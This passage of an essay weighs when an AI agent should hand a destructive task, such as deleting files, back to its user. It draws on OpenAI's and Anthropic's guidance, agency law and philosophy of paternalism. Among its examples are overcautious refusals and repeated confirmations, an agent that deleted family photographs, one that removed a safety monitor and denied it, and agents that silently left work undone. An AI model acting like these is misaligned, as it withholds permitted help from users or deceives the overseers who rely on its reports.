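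OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent. Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the test cases where it should have, so the estimate seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. If users caught only 13.6 percent, the risk would fall by about an eighth. The true reduction is probably between these two figures, because an email with the wrong name at the top is easier to spot than a bad shell command.

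Operator became part of ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused at the login page so that the user could take control of the browser and log in, and it took no screenshots while the user typed. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reports that it also refused high-risk actions such as bank transfers. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, which has a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers.

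The rules for that browser have loosened quickly. At its launch in July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users that it couldn't sign in to websites or make payments. If a task needed either, the agent stopped and returned the page to the user. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the change on logins to August 25. Under OpenAI's current rules, the division of work is as follows:

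| Step | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Signing in | The user, through a secure form that hides the password from the model |
| Payments, bookings and actions that are hard to reverse | The agent, after the user confirms |
| A step on which the agent is stuck | The user, who takes over the browser |
| A step that the website or ChatGPT doesn't allow | The user, or nobody |

OpenAI no longer lists the tasks its browser declines, though it warns that ChatGPT may restrict some actions. Since November 13, some American subscribers have been able to let their always-on dots pay with a saved card, according to OpenAI's release notes. The user reviews the seller, items and total, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI recommends that developers who build their own computer-using agents keep users in control of purchases and destructive changes.

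OpenAI's agent thus used to hand payments back to the user and now asks for confirmation instead. It still leaves passwords to the user, but mainly so that the model never sees them, as a person is no better than an agent at typing one. None of these rules requires the agent to hand back a deletion because the user would make fewer mistakes.

A handover can also fail. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the browser agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over manually when the reviewer couldn't, in some cases because the interface had frozen. An agent should make sure the user can reach the files before handing back a deletion.

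### Clearing the folder, and when to hand it back

With these options, the agent in the running example rarely needs to decline. It can list the fourteen installers, move only those files to the trash and tell the user where they are. If the trash works and the agent has good reason to think the files are installers, it doesn't need to ask first, because the user can read the list afterwards and restore any file. When mistakes are this easy to undo, handing the task back makes sense only if the agent is much more careless than the user.

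An agent that is good at finding files but unsure of its delete command can leave just the deletion to the user. It might gather the installers in a folder named "To delete" and ask the user to look inside and drag the folder to the trash, which takes perhaps ten seconds. This avoids the risk of a badly written delete command, although the agent could still overwrite something when it moves the files. The user might also drag the folder to the trash without opening it, which is no more of a check than clicking "yes".

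An agent has more reason to hand a deletion back to the user when nobody can undo it. Suppose the disk is full and the user asks the agent to empty the trash, which holds thirty gigabytes. Moving the files elsewhere on the same disk would free no space. The user can't undo the deletion either, so doing it by hand is safer only if the user looks through the trash and recognises files worth keeping that the agent would miss. If an external drive is available, copying the doubtful files there first would be better than having either the agent or the user empty the trash straight away.

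When an agent can't tell beforehand what its action will do, it should hand the task to the user only if the user can find out. For example, many programs have a button labelled "Free up space" or "Reset", and an agent working through a command line may find only an equivalent command with no description. If the program shows a person at the screen what it will remove, the user should press the button. If it doesn't, the user would be taking the same risk as the agent, so the agent should suggest making a backup or leaving the job undone.

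In other cases the user can easily see what the agent chose, but checking whether it chose well takes almost as long as doing the task by hand. Suppose a user wants to delete the worst of forty holiday photographs. The agent can pick out the blurred ones, but a blurred picture may be the only one of a grandparent laughing. To check the selection, the user has to look at all forty, which is most of the work of choosing. At two seconds each, that takes 80 seconds whether or not the agent has chosen first. A user who cares about the pictures should therefore choose them by hand, though one who would never look at them again might be content to let the agent move its choices to the trash unchecked.

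## What developers and professions expect of a helper

Product rules can specify who types a password or approves a payment, but they can't cover every task. For the rest, OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on general principles, which both companies publish. Lawyers and others who act on someone else's behalf have worked under comparable rules for much longer.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core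 Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty. An agent that has doubts about a delete command but runs it without mentioning them could fall short on both.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to an older one in philosophy and practice. In the older version, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) illustrated a misunderstood task with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, which is close to what happened to the family photographs in Claude Cowork. OpenAI listed deleting a user's files among the side effects an agent should control. It told models to keep their actions narrow, avoid unpleasant surprises and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, an agent might back up the files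 or do a dry run, rehearsing the step without changing anything.

In one of OpenAI's worked examples, which resembles the Downloads case, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the assistant takes on the task but suggests a safer method. It warns that mistakes could be hard to undo, offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them, and asks whether the user wants anything done differently. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant starts deleting right away.

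OpenAI also wants the agent and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. Agents should not ask for approval of trivial actions, because users could get into the habit of approving everything. If the user's goals are unclear, the agent should try to minimise the irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* similarly describes an agent that fills in details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

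OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision. The assistant should refuse a request only when the "chain of command" requires it to. This chain ranks OpenAI's firm rules above developers' instructions, and those above users' instructions.

Two of OpenAI's October 2026 changes are relevant to small deletions. OpenAI moved the control of side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which a user can override explicitly, so a user can tell the agent to skip the backup. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment from Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI also added a passage on what a user might want after further thought. For example, an agent can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but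 it must not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to the company's general-access Claude models and is the "final authority" on what Anthropic wants from them. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Given that emphasis, the text Anthropic published in January 2026 contains little about files specifically. But Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because that is when stopping for a person's approval is most likely to be worth the delay. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as making its choices easy to reverse.

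Anthropic treats unhelpfulness as a real downside, though sometimes an acceptable one, and regards excessive caution as a risk too. If Claude declines a task, it should say so openly. It can also help with part of the task or suggest a safer way to reach the same goal. Users have the right to make decisions about their own affairs, so if Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can object but should then try to fix it the user's way.

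### What both companies leave out

Neither company's guidance on destructive actions tells the agent to consider how easily the user could do the task. Of the terms in the break-even comparison, both companies cover the agent's chance of error (*p*), the loss (*L*) and the attention a confirmation takes (*c*), but leave out the user's own chance of error (*q*) and the extra effort of the manual route (*E*). None of the changes OpenAI announced in October fills this gap. The question doesn't arise in the email example, because sorting six months of promotions by hand would take so long that nobody would suggest it.

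The principles' implications for the installers therefore have to be inferred. The table gives a plausible reading, which neither company has endorsed.

| Situation | What the principles seem to imply |
|---|---|
| The agent can use the trash | Move the installers there and tell the user which files they were |
| The agent can't use the trash, but the disk has room | Move the installers to a dated folder and say where they are |
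| The agent can only delete permanently, and the user is at the computer | List the files, explain that its own deletion would be permanent and the file manager's would not, and let the user choose |
| The agent can only delete permanently, and the user is away | Leave the installers until the user returns, unless something urgent depends on the space |
| The user knows the risk and still wants the agent to do it | Delete exactly the files on the list |

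The first two rows follow from the preference for reversible steps. The third follows from being honest about uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. On this reading, an agent may mention or recommend the manual route but shouldn't insist on it, because OpenAI tells models not to refuse without a reason in the chain of command. OpenAI lets a model set aside an instruction that is beyond its abilities, if it says so, but this exception hardly applies to an agent that deletes the wrong file once in 1,000 jobs, since it is able to delete files.

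OpenAI also wants agents to choose methods that disrupt the user as little as possible. Thirty seconds of sorting is still a small disruption, so even recommending it is justified only if it makes the task actually safer.

Actual agents may behave differently from either document. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier Model Spec, GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Those figures cover every kind of behaviour, including tone, so they don't measure how often a model follows the rules on deletion. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI still admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before it updated the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's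 behaviour might not always match the constitution.

### The case for doing as asked

The user could have opened the file manager but chose to ask the agent instead. Perhaps they find the job dull, or they are writing something and don't want to stop. Someone who asks an assistant to order a taxi doesn't want an explanation of how the taxi app works, even if ordering one takes thirty seconds. The request is some evidence that avoiding the chore is worth more to the user than the 17 cents in the earlier example.

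Each returned chore is a small interruption, but the interruptions add up. Suppose a user leaves an agent with twenty chores before going to lunch, and each chore independently has a one in twenty chance of being handed back. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one will still be waiting when the user returns. The user therefore has to check whether the work is finished, and checking is much of what they hoped to avoid. They may also stop delegating jobs that the agent does better than they do. An agent that hands back too many chores ends up offering little more than instructions, which a chatbot without tools could have provided.

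This is a strong argument against a general rule that agents should hand back short, destructive jobs. It is weaker against an agent that rarely hands them back, and an agent that can use the trash should seldom need to. It also depends on the user having known what they were choosing. A user who assumes that deleted files go to the trash has agreed to a recoverable deletion, but an agent using a permanent delete command would remove the files for good.

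### Keeping the files is part of the job

Anthropic's constitution distinguishes what a person immediately wants from the goal behind it and from the standards they would expect without stating them. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the installers from a folder that also contains their lease. The user's goal may be a tidy folder or more disk space, and they surely expect the agent to keep the lease even if they don't say so. OpenAI similarly tells its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording.

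If helpfulness means serving the user's whole purpose, an agent that clears the folder in four seconds but deletes the user's lease has not been helpful, and one that suggests using the file manager may have been. This argument is sound, but it supports caution more directly than it supports handing the job back, because the user also wants to spend their time on something else. Moving the files to a trash folder saves the user that time and keeps the lease recoverable.

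The reply also depends on the user being able to do the task more safely than the agent. If the user were more careless, an agent that handed over the job to protect the files would make losing them more likely.

Another danger is that an agent could defend almost any refusal by appealing to what the user really wants. A reasonable safeguard would be to require a specific explanation. A warning like "Your files may be at risk" applies to every deletion, so the user learns nothing from it. "My delete command skips the trash, and your file manager doesn't" identifies a danger that deleting the files by hand would remove, and the user can check whether it is true.

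### What people accept from human helpers

For hard cases, Anthropic suggests that Claude consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for how Claude differs from that person. Human helpers sometimes hand work back. Removal firms, for example, commonly ask customers to carry their own passports, jewellery and personal papers. The customer can bag these in a minute and they could be impossible to replace, which is much the same reasoning as in the advice about installers. Customers don't think the firm unhelpful, because it still moves their furniture, but they would if it also asked them to carry their books.

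Phone repairers often ask customers to back up their phones before leaving them at the shop. The step is quick, the reason for it is obvious, and the repairer does the rest. An agent that finds installer files and leaves only their permanent deletion to the user asks for something similar. An agent that returns the whole request with a page of instructions is more like a repairer who expects the customer to fix the phone.

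### Duties in agency law

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises American common law on people who act for others. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it. It doesn't bind courts, but they often rely on it. It defines an "agent" as a person who acts on behalf of another person, the "principal", and under the principal's control.

Under Section 8.08, a human agent must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances, and one who claims special skill must meet the standard of people who have it. An office assistant asked to clear a folder would ordinarily move the files to the trash. By that standard, an AI agent that permanently erased them when it could have used the trash would be careless, even if they were the right files to delete.

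Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts it knows or should know, if the principal would want to know them or they are material to the agent's duties. The fact that the agent's command can't be undone qualifies, but the existence of the file manager hardly does, because nearly every user knows about it. If AI agents had the same duty, they would have to explain the difference between the two routes, and the user could judge which is safer. An agent's error rate would also be material, but the agent can't know it unless its developer has measured it.

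Section 8.09 requires a human agent to stay within their authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who thinks an instruction is unwise can say so, or can quit by telling the principal, though they may owe compensation if quitting breaks a contract. They can't keep the job and leave the work undone without saying so, as some AI agents did in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

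Negligence law even has a version of the break-even rule. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was on board to look after it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken the precaution of keeping someone there if its burden, *B*, was less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

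*B* < *PL*

If the precaution is having the user do the task by hand, the burden is the user's extra effort and the benefit is the reduction in expected loss. Comparing the two gives the break-even rule. But the barge's owner would have paid for the precaution, whereas an agent that hands back a deletion leaves the work to the user. A helper with a duty of care should first take the precautions it can take itself, such as listing the files or moving them to the trash, and ask the user to take only those that remain.

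The law of care also differs from the break-even rule when a loss happens despite proper care. An assistant who checks everything properly and still deletes the lease may have breached no duty, but the user has still lost the lease, and that loss counts in full under the break-even rule.

### Competence in the legal profession

Professional rules are more explicit about when a helper should not act alone. Rule 1.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most American states have adopted in some form, requires a lawyer to have "the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". The official comments add that the lawyer should prepare more when more is at stake. Judgments of competence also consider whether the lawyer could consult a lawyer known to be competent or refer the case to one. A lawyer who lacks the needed skill may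 acquire it through study. In an emergency, a lawyer may give limited help without the usual skill if finding another lawyer would be impractical.

Much of this applies to AI agents too. An agent that doesn't recognise an archive can study it by listing its contents. An agent has a better excuse for acting despite some doubt if a backup will fail within the hour because the disk is full. The comment about stakes is a useful reminder that short jobs can need care, since a simple filing can decide a case.

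But Rule 1.1 directs the lawyer to a more competent lawyer, while the agent in the Downloads case would hand the job back to the user, who is in the client's position. Most people hire a lawyer for work they can't do well themselves, so the rule has little need to cover whether the client would do better. Rule 1.2(c) is a closer match because it lets a lawyer limit the scope of the work if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. A lawyer might draft a set of court papers and leave the client to file them and appear before the judge. An agent that gathers the installers and leaves the deletion to the user divides the work in a similar way. The consent requirement suggests that the agent should offer and explain this arrangement, not simply stop halfway.

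### Who pays for a mistake

The comparison with human helpers is weakest on liability. A lawyer who botches a case may have to compensate the client and may lose their licence. An AI agent has no money, insurance or licence to lose. A comment to section 1.04 of the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which cannot be agents in the legal sense. If an AI agent deletes the lease, any liability would therefore fall on a person or company, possibly the user who gave the instruction.

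A helper's insurance also affects when the user should take over. Suppose a human assistant's insurer would repay 4,000 dollars of a 5,000-dollar loss, leaving the user to bear 1,000 dollars. A user who never made mistakes should then run the installers by hand only if the assistant's error rate were above 1 in 6,000. With an AI agent and no compensation, the threshold is 1 in 30,000, so the user should demand a lower error rate from the agent than from an insured person. Insurance makes much less difference for photographs that money can't replace.

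A developer may have to pay for losses its agent causes, though its terms of service will usually try to limit what it owes. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and covers the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. A user would still have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss, which could be hard if the user had told the agent to "delete the old installers".

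Liability affects how far a user can trust a suggestion to do a job by hand. A removal firm that won't carry jewellery is protecting itself as well as its customer. An AI agent has no such interest, so in principle its advice could be more disinterested, but its developer does have an interest in avoiding blame. If an agent loses a user's lease, the result can be a lawsuit or a news story, while nobody reports spending thirty seconds clearing a folder that the agent could safely have cleared. A developer that trained its agents mainly to avoid blame would therefore have them hand too many tasks back to users.

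## Whether sending the user to do it by hand is paternalistic

A developer that fears blame has a selfish reason to make its agents hand deletions back to the user. But even an agent that does so purely for the user's sake can seem paternalistic, as if it were treating an adult like a child. The user owns the files, asked for a clean folder, and may resent advice on how to run their own computer. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how hard the agent presses its advice and on what counts as paternalism, which philosophers dispute.

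### Mill, Dworkin and Feinberg

The modern debate begins with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which Mill argues that others may interfere with an adult's liberty to prevent harm to other people, but not merely for the adult's own good. He objected to compulsion but, as Cholbi (2016) points out in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, expressly allowed people to reason with someone, persuade them and entreat them. A friend could therefore argue with you about your Downloads folder, but couldn't lock you out of it for your own good.

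Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), found two kinds of argument in Mill. One is utilitarian and can establish only a presumption against interfering, because interference might sometimes do more good than harm. The other treats free choice as valuable in itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin proposes that someone acts paternalistically towards another person, by doing something or by omitting to do it, when three conditions hold:

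- The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person hasn't consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit the other person or promote their interests or values.

If an agent protects the lease by refusing to delete the installers, it acts for the user's own good and without the user's consent. It is much less clear that the refusal interferes with anything.

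Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard. A soft paternalist protects people only from choices that aren't voluntary, and may step in briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary. A hard paternalist will also override voluntary choices. In an example from Mill, a person is about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn them, perhaps because they speak another language, a soft paternalist would hold them back until it is clear that they know about the damage, then let them cross if they still want to.

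According to Jessica Begon's review *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Feinberg thought a choice was less than fully voluntary if the person was under coercion, didn't know the relevant facts, was upset, reasoned badly or hadn't considered the matter carefully. A user who thinks the agent's deletions go to the trash doesn't know a relevant fact, so a soft paternalist would let the agent pause to correct the mistake. But an agent can nearly always warn the user, while the bystander in the bridge example uses force only because a warning wouldn't work. The example therefore supports warning the user much better than it supports refusing the task.

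### Whether withholding help can be paternalistic

A user whose agent refuses to delete files can still delete them in the file manager. If paternalism requires what Dworkin called "interference with a person's liberty of action" in 1972, refusing to help does not seem paternalistic.

In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) tests this view with a story. Fatima is losing her hearing because she goes to loud concerts without earplugs, and she can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car. Rob hides his own keys to save her hearing. He has a right to keep his car at home, yet many people would call this paternalistic. Groll thinks Feinberg would probably disagree, because Rob hasn't limited Fatima's liberty.

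Seana Shiffrin's (2000) account of paternalism, which Groll quotes in full, explains why people might object to Rob. On this account, a person can be paternalistic by failing to act as well as by acting. They aim to affect someone else, or something in that person's sphere of control, and substitute their own judgement or agency for the other person's because they think theirs is better in some respect. The matter must also be properly the other person's to decide, but that person need not lose any freedom. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, adapts one of Shiffrin's examples, in which a student refuses to help another with a maths problem because she thinks it would be better for the other to work it out alone.

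Whether an omission is paternalistic can depend on the reason for it. Cornell observes in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that a host who serves no dessert because the guests are getting fat is being paternalistic. A host who does so to save money is not, though the guests have no right to dessert in either case. Guests denied dessert because of their weight could resent it even if they could buy a cake on the way home, and a user sent to the file manager could make the same complaint. Shiffrin's account seems the better guide to what people dislike about such refusals, even if the narrower account is a better guide to what a state may forbid.

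Rob's car also differs from an AI agent because Fatima has no claim on the car, while the user may pay a monthly fee for the agent and run it on their own computer. The user doesn't own the model, and the developer's terms may allow it to refuse, but they still have a better claim to the agent's help than Fatima has to a lift. Withholding that help is therefore a little closer to hiding Fatima's own keys.

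An AI agent may not have motives in the way a person does, so accounts that define paternalism by motive are hard to apply to it. Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which we define by a cruel person's state of mind even though people can also be cruel without meaning to. One could instead look at why the developer trained the agent to refuse. Cornell avoids the problem by arguing that paternalistic behaviour is offensive because it expresses that the other person can't make good judgements for themselves. An agent's message can express that whether or not the agent has motives.

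### Four replies to the same request

Suppose the agent can only delete files permanently, while the user's file manager moves them to the trash. The table applies the two accounts to four replies, assuming that the agent's only goal is to protect the user.

| Reply | If paternalism requires a loss of liberty | On Shiffrin's account |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the manual route once | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic, because the user still decides |
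| Recommend the manual route, but do the job if asked | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic if the advice is honest |
| Require a second confirmation | Hardly, since it costs a few seconds | Depends on whether the question tells the user anything new |
| Refuse outright | Usually not, since the user can delete the files by hand | Paternalistic |

Mentioning the manual route could count as paternalistic only on a very loose definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts reminders and warnings as "nudges", which steer people without removing any option. He and the economist Richard Thaler describe nudging as a mild, "libertarian" paternalism, and Thaler has even called it paternalism to give someone accurate directions to the subway. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that if the term is used this way, it is a mystery why anyone ever had qualms about paternalism.

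A recommendation puts more pressure on the user, but it works by giving reasons. Cholbi holds that paternalism is wrong when it bypasses or replaces a person's own reasoning, which is why persuading someone with reasons isn't paternalistic. This defense doesn't apply if the agent exaggerates. An agent that says the user "could lose everything", when the real danger is one wrong file in a folder, is trying to frighten the user into following its recommendation.

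The second confirmation is harder to classify. If the user approved the list without knowing that the deletion would be permanent, asking again with that fact added is soft paternalism at most, and few people would object. If the agent had already told them this when it first asked, asking again implies that they didn't mean their answer. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating the ethics of agents, counts seeking confirmation towards preserving the user's autonomy. That is reasonable for one informative question, but an agent shouldn't earn more credit for repeating it.

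Repetition can also make mild pressure offensive. Cornell imagines a husband who reschedules his overworked wife's unimportant Friday meeting and drags her away for a weekend of sailing. Another husband says he respects his wife's choices, but he hides her phone, delays passing on messages from work and gets their daughter to ring the office. Cornell finds the second husband more objectionable, though he uses less force. An agent that recommends the file manager before every weekly clean-up may annoy people more than one that refuses a single dangerous deletion and explains why. Users already complain about over-escalation, and most need to be told about the trash only once.

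The two accounts disagree about refusal. On the narrower view, an agent that refuses has only declined to take part, while on Shiffrin's it has decided for the user that their files are worth more than their convenience. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, likewise counts ignoring a person's request as one way of taking over a decision that is theirs to make, and lists personal possessions among the matters a person controls.

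### Whether the agent is judging itself or the user

An agent accused of paternalism can reply that it doubts itself, not the user. Saying "My delete command might remove the wrong files" doesn't question the user's competence, just as a plumber who admits to never having repaired this kind of boiler isn't being patronising. If anything, an agent that recommends doing the task by hand is treating the user as more reliable than itself, which is the reverse of the attitude in Shiffrin's definition.

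An agent's doubt about its own skill is a good reason to mention or recommend the manual route, but a poor reason to refuse, because refusing also means judging whether the saved effort is worth the risk. Suppose the agent estimates that it would make a 5,000-dollar mistake once in 1,000 jobs and that the user never would, so delegating loses 5 dollars per job on average. A user who understands this and still delegates may value escaping the chore at more than 5 dollars, or may know that the mistake would lose them far less than 5,000. Even an agent that is modest about its own skill overrules the user on both points when it refuses, and it knows very little about either.

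The break-even rule can itself be insulting, because an agent that follows it closely will hand deletions back to careful users and do them itself for careless ones. Telling someone "I'd better do this, because you would probably delete the wrong thing" is more condescending than sending them to the file manager. The agent can avoid this by talking about the tools, since whether a command uses the trash doesn't depend on the user. A tester can check whether the agent is sincere by changing only the user. If it warns only people who spell badly or sound elderly, its warnings are based on a judgment of the user rather than the tools.

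A helper can also refuse for its own sake. Groll notes that if Rob mainly wants to avoid helping to damage Fatima's hearing, his refusal may not be straightforwardly paternalistic. A human assistant might similarly be unwilling to be the one who erases a friend's only photographs of a parent. An AI agent probably has no comparable stake, but its developer has a stake in avoiding blame. Hausman mentions a test for mixed motives, which asks whether the same policy would exist without the non-paternalistic reasons for it. If a developer would drop its rule against permanent deletion as soon as nobody could blame it, the rule isn't paternalistic, though it may still be bad for users.

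### When the user knows the risk and insists

Suppose the agent explains that its command would delete the files permanently, that it gets about one such job in 1,000 wrong, and that the file manager would move them to the trash instead. The user answers, "I know, but please do it anyway." The user has now taken the agent's unreliability into account, so if the agent still refuses, it can no longer say that it is only doubting itself. It must think that the user has weighed the risk badly, which makes the refusal paternalistic on Shiffrin's account. Because the user's choice is informed, the refusal is also hard paternalism.

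The agent might doubt that the user's choice is informed. People often approve things by habit, as most of Anthropic's testers did with a plainly dangerous command. A soft paternalist could justify one further check that the user can't answer by reflex, such as "Do you still need the archive called scans-old?" But an agent that waited for a fully considered choice would get little done, because people rarely think carefully about installers. Begon cites the philosopher Richard Arneson's argument that a person's settled values can include acting on impulse. The agent should therefore check whether the user is missing any facts and let the user decide how long to think.

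Dworkin distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A man who steps out of a window because he expects to float is wrong about a fact, and even a cautious paternalist would restrain him. A user who wrongly believes there is a backup has made the same kind of mistake, and the agent should say so if it can see that the backup failed months ago. But not caring about old photographs isn't a mistake of fact, even if the agent's developer might care about them.

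The best argument for refusing anyway is that the user loses only thirty seconds and may keep something irreplaceable. Cholbi accepts that a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong of paternalism, and thinks the wrong varies with how far the act intrudes on a person's reasoning. Feinberg, as Begon quotes him, insisted that there is "no such thing as a 'trivial interference' with personal sovereignty". That seems too strict for a thirty-second chore. But an agent rarely knows that the benefit is large. When it does know, because it has opened the archive and found the only copy of the lease, it can tell the user. Few users will then insist that the agent go ahead, and those who do presumably have a reason.

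An agent that gives in should still do the job as safely as the request allows, but it must not hide its precautions from the user. If it reports a permanent deletion while keeping a hidden copy in case the user has regrets, it has deceived the user for their own good. Dworkin counts lying and withholding information a person has a right to among the clear cases of interference, so the hidden copy is paternalistic even on an account that excuses a refusal. The copy could also do harm, since some people delete files so that nobody else can find them.

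An agent should not confuse being unwilling to do a task with being unable to do it. It can decline without overruling the user only if it can't provide what they asked for, such as when it has no access to the folder or would pick the wrong files half the time.

Users can also authorise a refusal in advance. Groll argues that a professor who requires drafts for the students' own good isn't being paternalistic, because students authorise this by taking the course. A user who has told the agent never to erase anything permanently has likewise authorised it to refuse. If they later ask for a permanent deletion, the agent can remind them of the setting and ask whether they want to change it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which argues that conversational agents or the companies behind them should have duties like a trustee's, similarly describes the right role as that of an adviser who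 guides the user and respects their autonomy.

### When thirty seconds is the wrong estimate

People can stay in charge of a task without doing it by hand. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) draws on a feminist account of autonomy, which holds that people can exercise autonomy by delegating tasks to others who carry out their decisions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support people's control over their own lives, and gives credit to an assistant that won't make an important decision for the user, such as whether to quit a job. An agent that asks the user which old files matter also leaves a decision to the user. But if the user has already chosen the fourteen installers, sending the user to the file manager gives them more work and no further decision to make.

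Doing a task by hand takes some people considerable effort. Blind people generally use a computer with a keyboard instead of a mouse and a screen reader that speaks the contents of the screen one item at a time. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy et al., 2026) lists familiar difficulties with this, such as finding controls, following changes on the screen and recovering from errors. A practised screen-reader user may clear a folder quickly, but advice to "sort by type and drag across the installers" is useless to them. Someone with a tremor may see the files clearly but still be likely to drop one in the wrong folder.

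Kodandaram and colleagues gave eight blind people an agent to use on their own Windows computers for three weeks, and collected 1,258 commands in 12 applications. The agent ran on GPT-5, a model now several generations old. It completed 52.5 percent of the commands and partly completed about another third. When the researchers re-ran the same commands with four other models, the best completed 48.5 percent. Current models surely do better, but the study shows why an agent isn't automatically a good substitute when a task is hard to do by hand.

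The same faults could make the agent's instructions for doing the job by hand wrong. In about a quarter of its failed attempts, GPT-5 tried to use controls that didn't exist or were somewhere else. It looked for Word's password protection under the wrong tab, and it wrongly told one participant that Word had no custom margins. A blind user, who can't glance at the screen to check an instruction as a sighted user can, may spend minutes searching for a button that isn't there. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) adds that current agents overlook how people with little or no sight use their computers. An agent that hands a task back should therefore check its directions against what is on the screen and give them as keyboard steps if the user needs that.

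Confirmation lists also take longer for these users. If a screen reader needs three seconds for each file name, fourteen names take 42 seconds, compared with the five seconds assumed earlier. The agent could instead say that twelve files are installers from well-known companies and read out only the two it isn't sure about.

Disabled users may still want control over what an agent does. Kodandaram's participants wanted it to explain its plans and get their approval before it deleted content or changed files. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some kept banking, passwords and personal documents away from the agent. Others hoped to learn the steps, and one said that with good guidance "I can learn to do it myself the next time". An offer to explain the manual steps would help that person rather than dismiss them. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*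 similarly reports that many older adults prefer agents that act only when asked, so that they keep the final say.

A refusal is easier to count as paternalism when the user has no practical alternative. If someone can't use the file manager, an agent that won't delete their files is less like Rob with his car and more like a relative who hides a person's glasses. The refusal determines whether the user can act at all, so even an account on which paternalism requires a loss of liberty could plausibly count it as paternalism.

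The agent shouldn't guess who these users are. Begon warns that soft paternalism can become a pretext for distrusting groups whom people already regard as incompetent. An agent risks this if it infers from someone's age or hesitant typing that they can't manage a file manager, but if it assumes everybody can, it will fail those who can't. Asking "Would you like to do this step yourself, or shall I?" avoids both errors, and the user can answer without disclosing a disability.

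### When other people could lose the files

Mill's principle protects choices that concern only the person making them. The Claude Cowork user who lost the family photographs may have been free to risk their own copies, but the pictures presumably mattered to the rest of the family too. Similarly, deleting a file from a synchronised team folder usually removes it for everyone, and the user can't consent on behalf of the other members.

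An agent that objects to protect someone other than the user isn't being paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, which covers only acts done for the good of the person they interfere with. Grill (2015) argues in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons* that opposition to paternalism is best understood as excluding certain facts from counting as reasons. On this view, the danger to the user's own lease may not count as a reason for overruling an informed user, but the danger to a flatmate's lease in the same folder still does.

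Delegating a task can be sensible for the user but unfair to a group. Suppose the user shares a folder with four other people, and a mistaken deletion would cost each of the five $1,000. Delegating saves the user 17 cents' worth of effort, but the agent's chance of making the mistake is 1 in 10,000 higher than the user's. That adds 10 cents to the user's expected loss, so delegating looks worthwhile. It also adds 40 cents to the other four people's combined expected loss, and they gain nothing. If the losses to all five counted, delegating would be worthwhile only if the gap were below about 1 in 30,000, rather than about 1 in 6,000, and the user should do the job by hand.

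Handing the task back protects other people only if the user is more careful than the agent. If the user wants to delete a folder that their colleagues still need, deleting it by hand will do just as much damage. The agent should then point out that the folder is shared and suggest that the user ask their colleagues first or move any files colleagues might need somewhere everyone can reach. If the user only wants to free space on their own disk, many syncing services can remove the local copy and keep the shared one.

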